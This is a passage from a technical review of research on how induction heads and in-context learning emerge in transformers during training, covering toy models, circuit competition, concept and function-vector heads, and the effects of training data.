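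To rule this out, the team trained another network on data that only the hybrid could solve. They took its layer-2 and output weights at different points in training and held them fixed in networks that had to learn from context. Weights taken after about 10 to 32 million sequences allowed in-context learning to emerge, but earlier and later ones did not. The network had probably not learned enough matching and copying at the earlier points, and the later weights were perhaps too specialised for the hybrid.

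The hybrid, however, does not seem to need in-context learning. When the team prevented layer 1 from attending to previous tokens, the hybrid emerged at about the usual time. The two still compete, because networks that had already learned the hybrid fully did not acquire in-context learning when training continued on the ordinary data.

### Making in-context learning last

Singh and colleagues extended their toy model to include both strategies. With single numbers in place of vectors, the loss is

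$$\text{loss} = \left[(1-abc)^2+\mu\right](1-dbc)^2+\kappa a^2d^2$$

Here $a$ stands for previous-token attention in layer 1 and $d$ for attention to the current position. Both strategies need $b$ and $c$, which represent layer 2. The last term, with strength $\kappa$, penalises having $a$ and $d$ at the same time. Either strategy can bring the loss to zero if $\mu$ is zero, but only the hybrid can if $\mu$ is above zero.

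In the simulations, $d$ was a much longer vector than $a$ and so took longer to learn. With $\mu = 0.1$, in-context learning appeared first and then gave way to the hybrid, but with $\mu = 0$ it stayed.

This suggested removing whatever made in-context learning slightly worse than the hybrid. In the ordinary data, the network had to match the query to a different drawing of the same character in the context. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing in both places, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network with eight pairs in the context, but that result is less conclusive because in-context learning had not faded completely by the end of the comparison run.

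These findings limit the scope of Nguyen and Reddy's assumption that memorising and in-context learning use largely independent parts of the network. The assumption worked well in their network, where an MLP could memorise items by itself. Singh and colleagues' main network had no MLP, so the hybrid had to work mostly through attention. When they added MLPs, in-context learning rose and fell similarly in the main setting, but with only five drawings per class it faded and later returned. How much of the network the two strategies share probably depends on both the architecture and the data.

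The two studies also explain transience differently. Nguyen and Reddy attribute it to a penalty on large weights, which gradually removes an in-context circuit that has become less useful. Singh and colleagues argue that the hybrid takes over the layer-1 heads that the circuit needs.

### How much memorising slows the induction circuit

Musat et al. (2026) calculated how much memorising can slow an induction circuit that has its own separate route. Their network predicts the second token of a pair. Common tokens have a usual partner, but the context sometimes gives a different one. For example, "Alan" might usually be followed by "Turing", but in some contexts by "Baker". Rare tokens have no usual partner to memorise.

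Let $f_r$ be the share of rare tokens and $f_v$ the share of common tokens whose usual partner is replaced. In a two-layer network with one head per layer, four of 28 numbers grew substantially. Three were $p$, $m$ and $r$, and the fourth was the strength of the memorised associations, which grew first. Once memorising is complete, it multiplies the gradient on the induction circuit by

$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

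If both shares are 0.1, the factor is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. The model predicts the other 81% of cases correctly from memory, so they leave almost no error for the induction circuit to reduce. If the model finishes memorising before the circuit has made much progress, the circuit should take roughly five times as long to form. If both shares are zero, the gradient disappears.

This formula is exact only when memorisation is complete and the vocabulary is very large. The proof also assumes that the query's usual partner never appears by chance in an irrelevant pair. The experiments use only 16 common tokens, so such coincidences would not be negligible.

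Removing parts of the trained network confirmed their roles. With only $p$, $m$ and $r$ left, accuracy on rare tokens was 75%, compared with 77% for the whole network, and removing any one of the three reduced it to 5% or less. With only the memorised associations left, accuracy on the memory questions was 99%. The whole network's accuracy on them was only 22%, presumably because the induction circuit kept copying irrelevant tokens from the context. A network can therefore score low on a memory test even when it has memorised the associations.

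Burstiness has the opposite effect to memorising. Musat and colleagues proved that if the relevant pair appears three times in a long context, the gradient on the induction circuit is about three times as large as when it appears once. Every copy pushes the weights in the same direction, while the effects of unrelated pairs average out. This approximation requires many more unrelated pairs than copies, so it would be rough for Chan and colleagues' sequences, where three of the eight pairs matched the query.

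### Competition between induction circuits

An induction circuit can form in several places in a network with more than two layers. Musat and colleagues studied three-layer networks with one head per layer, using only rare tokens so that memorising could not help. The previous-token head and the induction head could be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3.

Several thousand trials differed only in the starting match strengths of two circuits, one in layers 1 and 2 and the other in layers 2 and 3. All other relevant values started at zero. After training, each circuit was tested separately to see which performed best.

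The starting values determined which circuit won, but a high starting match strength did not always favour its own circuit. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its match strength started high. However, a high starting match strength in layers 1 and 2 often helped the circuit in layers 1 and 3. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both match strengths to start high.

A likely reason is that the two circuits that begin in layer 1 share a previous-token head. Early matching in layer 2 makes that head useful, so training develops it, and layer 3 can then use its output too. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it uses the same layers for different jobs. Giving it a head start can therefore hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3 and let the one in layers 1 and 2 win. The training curves appear to support this explanation, but the experiment trained only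 seven parameters, so competition in an ordinary network could be more complicated.

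## Heads that match longer or looser patterns, and evidence from language models

The induction heads discussed so far match a single token. An n-gram head compares the last $n-1$ tokens with every earlier stretch of the same length, and averages over the tokens that followed the matches. An induction head that averages over all its matches is the case $n = 2$. Suppose the context is

A B C D B A B C B D A B D A B ?

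| Tokens to match | Earlier matches | What followed | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | C, A, C, D, D | C 40%, D 40%, A 20% |
| A B | 3 | C, C, D | C 67%, D 33% |

The longer match makes C the best guess, but it rests on three examples instead of five.

To match two tokens, a head needs each position to hold a record of the two tokens before it. The first layer can collect these records with one head for each distance. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, proved that two attention layers can approximate an n-gram head well if the number of first-layer heads grows in proportion to $n$. The proof does not show that training will find this solution.

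### From counting states to counting pairs

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small attention-only transformers on Markov chains. They drew a new chain for every sequence, so there was nothing to memorise. Most chains had two or three states, and every set of transition probabilities was equally likely. If state $i$ has already occurred $c_i$ times with a successor, and state $j$ came next $c_{ij}$ times, a nearly optimal estimate of the probability of $j$ after $i$ is

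$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+s}$$

where $s$ is the number of states. An induction head can supply these counts by attending equally to every position that follows an earlier $i$.

The two-layer network first gave all states equal probability, then predicted each state according to how often it had occurred in the sequence, and finally used the pair counts. The loss fell quickly to the level of the single-state strategy, stayed almost flat for a long time, and then dropped close to the optimum. During the second drop, layer 1 learned to attend to the previous token and layer 2 to the tokens that had followed the current state. The loss of one-layer networks never dropped a second time.

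Edelman and colleagues tested whether the single-state strategy delays the induction head by training networks on chains in which single-state counts carried no useful information. These networks learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This is causal evidence that the training data produced the delay, but weaker evidence that the single-state strategy did, because the new chains may also have made the pair counts more informative. Edelman and colleagues conclude only that the simpler solution "may delay" the final one.

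In Reddy's classification task, by contrast, removing a poor strategy made the good one harder to learn. The two results are compatible if the effect of a poor strategy depends on which weights it trains. Guessing among the labels in the context strengthens the read-out $r$, which an induction circuit needs. Counting single states seems to pull layer 1 towards attending to the current token, but the circuit needs it to attend to the previous one.

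A simplified model with one set of weights per layer supports this account. For chains with two states, the first training step already favours matching each state with itself, but it shifts layer 1 mostly towards the current position. The previous position gets the largest weight only after the second step. Match strength $m$ therefore begins to grow before previous-token strength $p$, as in Muşat and colleagues' proof. The model also predicts that, as a side effect, layer 1 temporarily gives more weight to the positions three and five tokens back, as well as one back, and Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in the full transformers. However, the simplified model used single-state counts only briefly or not at all, so it does not fully explain the transformers' long plateau.

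When the next state depended on the previous two, a network with three heads per layer first predicted equal probabilities, then used the frequencies of single states, then of pairs, and finally of triples. Networks with one head per layer got no further than pairs.

### A fixed rule learned before the induction head

A network can also learn a simple solution first without affecting the induction head. Wang and colleagues analysed a network that has to produce two outputs from a sequence of $C$ random numbers. One is a fixed 4-gram rule, which copies the number two places before the last one, and the other is an in-context 2-gram, the output of an ordinary induction head. A different head in layer 2 learns each output.

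They trained layer 1 first, until it attended only to the previous token, and then held it fixed. Training layer 2 had four phases:

1. The network learns most of the 4-gram rule. The loss on this part falls by at least 99%, while the loss on the induction part falls by at most 1%.
2. The induction part stays on a plateau.
3. The induction head emerges, and the loss on its part falls by 99%.
4. Both parts converge.

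For long sequences and small starting weights, the length of the plateau is proportional to

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\,C\,\log(1/\sigma)}{w^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the 4-gram rule relative to the induction part, $\sigma$ is the starting size of the network's weights, and $w$ controls how sharply the target distinguishes matches from non-matches. The logarithm arises because match strength is the product of a query weight and a key weight. Each grows in proportion to the other, so both grow exponentially from a tiny start. The 4-gram head attends by position alone, and its attention depends on a single weight that grows at a steady rate from the beginning.

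Layer 1 is already complete, so a missing previous-token head cannot cause this plateau. Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments agree, since the loss still dropped suddenly when layer 1's function was already in place. The 4-gram rule isn't the cause either, because the two heads learn independently. A larger $\alpha$ lengthens the plateau only because it gives the induction part a smaller share of the target. The order in which a network learns two solutions is therefore weak evidence that one helps or hinders the other.

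### Matching by similarity

A fuzzy induction head gives weight to earlier passages that resemble the current one, even if they are not identical. Wang and colleagues' general definition covers both exact and fuzzy matching. The head predicts a weighted average of earlier tokens, in which the token at position $s$ has weight

$$\pi_s = \frac{e^{g(\text{end},\ \text{before } s)}}{\sum_u e^{g(\text{end},\ \text{before } u)}}$$

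"End" stands for the last $n-1$ tokens, "before $s$" for the $n-1$ tokens before position $s$, and $g$ for any measure of similarity between them. If $g$ is high only for identical stretches, the head is an n-gram head. If $g$ is also high for "The D" and "Mrs D", the head can copy the rest of "Dursley" after "The D". MLP layers help because they can compute similarities that attention alone can't.

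*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes "concept induction heads" in language models, which copy whole words or names instead of single tokens. For example, a model may split "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy the word, an ordinary induction head attends to "window", the next token, while a concept induction head attends to "ane", because models tend to store information about a whole word at its last token.

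To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues took each head's output just before a word was due to repeat and inserted it into a prompt that lacked the earlier occurrence. They then measured the change in the probability of the word's *second* token, which a head that only copies the next token should barely affect. The strongest effects for real names were at least three times as large as those for random strings of tokens.

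The team then disabled heads in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters by replacing each head's output with its average. Without the concept heads, the models got worse at translating words and giving synonyms but could still copy text exactly. Without the token-copying heads, most models could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate, though the result was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, one of a family of open models with published training snapshots. With the token-copying heads disabled, Meta's Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase when asked to copy, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines".

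These experiments provide causal evidence about finished models, but the evidence about how the heads form is weaker. Some of the strongest concept heads in OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, were good at copying single tokens earlier in training, so they may have developed from ordinary induction heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, and nobody intervened during training to test this explanation.

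### When the answer is not in the context

Even a fuzzy match fails if the context never contains the answer. To complete "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", a reader has to recognise the task and then remember Rome. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) adapts Reddy's classification task to this situation. Each of three tasks assigns its own labels to the same $K = 64$ classes. The context holds $N = 4$ item-label pairs from one task, none of them from the query's class. The network must memorise all three sets of labels and use the examples to choose the right set.

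A network with two attention layers, one head in each, and an MLP classifier learned this in three phases, each with a different circuit:

| Phase | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself | 30–40% |
| 2 | Query attends to the labels | Query attends to itself | About 75% |
| 3 | Each label attends to its item | Query attends to the labels | 100% |

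In phase 1, the network guesses which of the three tasks applies without using the context. In phase 3, layer 1 joins each item to its label, as the previous-token head does in an induction circuit.

Phase 2 is less obvious, since the network uses the labels without knowing which items they belong to. A simpler case shows why this helps. Suppose there are two tasks, each gives every class a different label, and no class has the same label in both. The query then has two candidate labels. If one of them appears in the context, it belongs to another item, so the other candidate must be right. The wrong candidate belongs to one of the $K-1$ other classes, four of which are in the context, so this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$. The accuracy is

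$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{2}{K-1}$$

or about 79% for $K = 8$ and 56% for $K = 32$. Networks restricted to the phase-2 circuit matched these predictions closely.

The early circuits don't seem to be necessary steps. With 128 or more classes, the network went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. With a lot of variation within each class, which makes memorising harder, it skipped both early phases. Changing the data therefore changed which circuits appeared.

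With two heads per layer, one head specialised in answering from memory while the other used the whole context. Accuracy rose much more smoothly, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. A smooth learning curve in a large model therefore does not rule out sudden changes in its circuits.

Minegishi and colleagues also looked for the phase-3 pattern in GPT2-XL by giving it reviews labelled by sentiment. Labels attended to their reviews mostly in early layers, and the query attended to the labels mostly in later ones. This fits the small network's final circuit, but it is a correlation in a trained model, so it doesn't show that GPT2-XL went through the same phases.

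### Do task heads begin as induction heads?

Language models have heads, called function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the opposite". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They identified function-vector heads by shuffling the answers in a prompt's examples, replacing one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measuring how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

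Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. But function-vector heads usually had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, so removing the strongest induction heads can also remove some heads that encode the task. In models with more than a billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads while keeping the function-vector heads reduced accuracy on ten-example tasks only slightly more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads that were not strong induction heads reduced accuracy much more.

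This is consistent with the findings of Olsson and colleagues because they measured a different ability, how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger.

Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads and function-vector heads through eight training snapshots of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

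Some function-vector heads have high induction scores that later fall. One explanation is that induction is a step toward the more abstract mechanism, though it can't be a necessary step for every head, because some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Another is that these heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because they divide their attention. However, function-vector heads with low induction scores still matter a great deal for accuracy, which is evidence against this explanation. The evidence about how function-vector heads form is correlational. Researchers could test for a causal link by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

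### What happens to induction heads that fade

A head whose induction score falls may still contribute to induction. Xu examined this in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, the three models whose early and final sets of induction heads overlapped by only about a third. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. In OLMo the circuit only gained heads, while the other two models also lost strong ones. OLMoE's two strongest early heads initially gave the correct position more than 150 times the attention it would get from an even spread, but at most three times by the end of training.

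Xu then removed fading heads to see whether they still mattered. In Pythia, they had become attention sinks, which attend to the first token whatever the text. Removing them early in training lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end did no harm. In OLMoE, the two strongest fading heads had instead come to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token. Removing one of them from the final model lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large loss given that the model's accuracy on this test was 4–5%.

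These heads may now help other heads locate the match. That would resemble the second mechanism Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, which uses the position of the previous occurrence. Removing the heads gives causal evidence about what they do, but not about why they changed. Xu had one training run per model, and only OLMoE had fading heads that remained useful. Xu also didn't test for function vectors, so some heads that left the induction circuit could have taken on the role that Yin and Steinhardt describe.

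### Which training conditions matter

Aoyama and colleagues' formula uses batch size (the number of sequences per update) and context size to predict when induction heads emerge. Its predictions correlate at 0.986 with the observed number of training tokens. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both numbers are calculated using batch size and context size. But both settings do causally affect the timing, since the team varied each while holding the other fixed. The evidence that model size doesn't matter is partly observational, because the team trained models of up to 350 million parameters themselves but relied on existing Pythia models for larger sizes.

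The team tested whether longer contexts help through extra tokens per update or extra repeated word pairs by selecting natural text with different amounts of repetition while keeping batch and context size fixed. More repetition had no significant effect on when induction heads began to form, but once they had begun, they developed faster and reached higher scores. No induction heads formed when only 30% of text chunks contained a repeated pair. The earlier start with longer contexts therefore seems to come from the extra tokens per update.

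In artificial text, the team controlled the frequency and reliability of repeated pairs directly. Their fitted boundary for head formation is

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

For heads to form when the first token of an earlier pair returns at 10% of positions, the second must follow it about 37% of the time. This threshold rises to about 89% when the first token returns at only 1% of positions. The total number of repeated pairs is not enough to predict whether heads form. They formed when the first token returned at 10% of positions and the second followed it 90% of the time, but not when these two values were swapped, although both settings repeat the same number of pairs. Because the team set these values in the training data, this is causal evidence, though only for small models with contexts of 64 tokens.

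*Mechanistic Data Attribution* traced induction heads to particular samples of natural text. The method estimates how much a head's score would change if a sample had more weight in training. Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database entries and even meaningless repeated strings. The experimenters retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters and changed at most 10% of the samples. Removing influential samples delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating them sped it up. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores in all cases.

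The evidence that influential samples are spread evenly over training covers only a window around the heads' sudden formation, because calculating influence for the full run required too much computation. It is more convincing because influential samples from earlier or later in training also worked better than random ones when they replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400–1,500. Formation therefore doesn't seem to depend on special text arriving at the right moment. The token reweighting in *Patterning* is also causal evidence that the data control the process.

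The same changes to the data that made induction heads form sooner also improved in-context learning, by Olsson and colleagues' measure, and those that made the heads form later worsened it. This doesn't show that the heads cause the whole improvement, because repetitive text could also train other parts of the model to use context.
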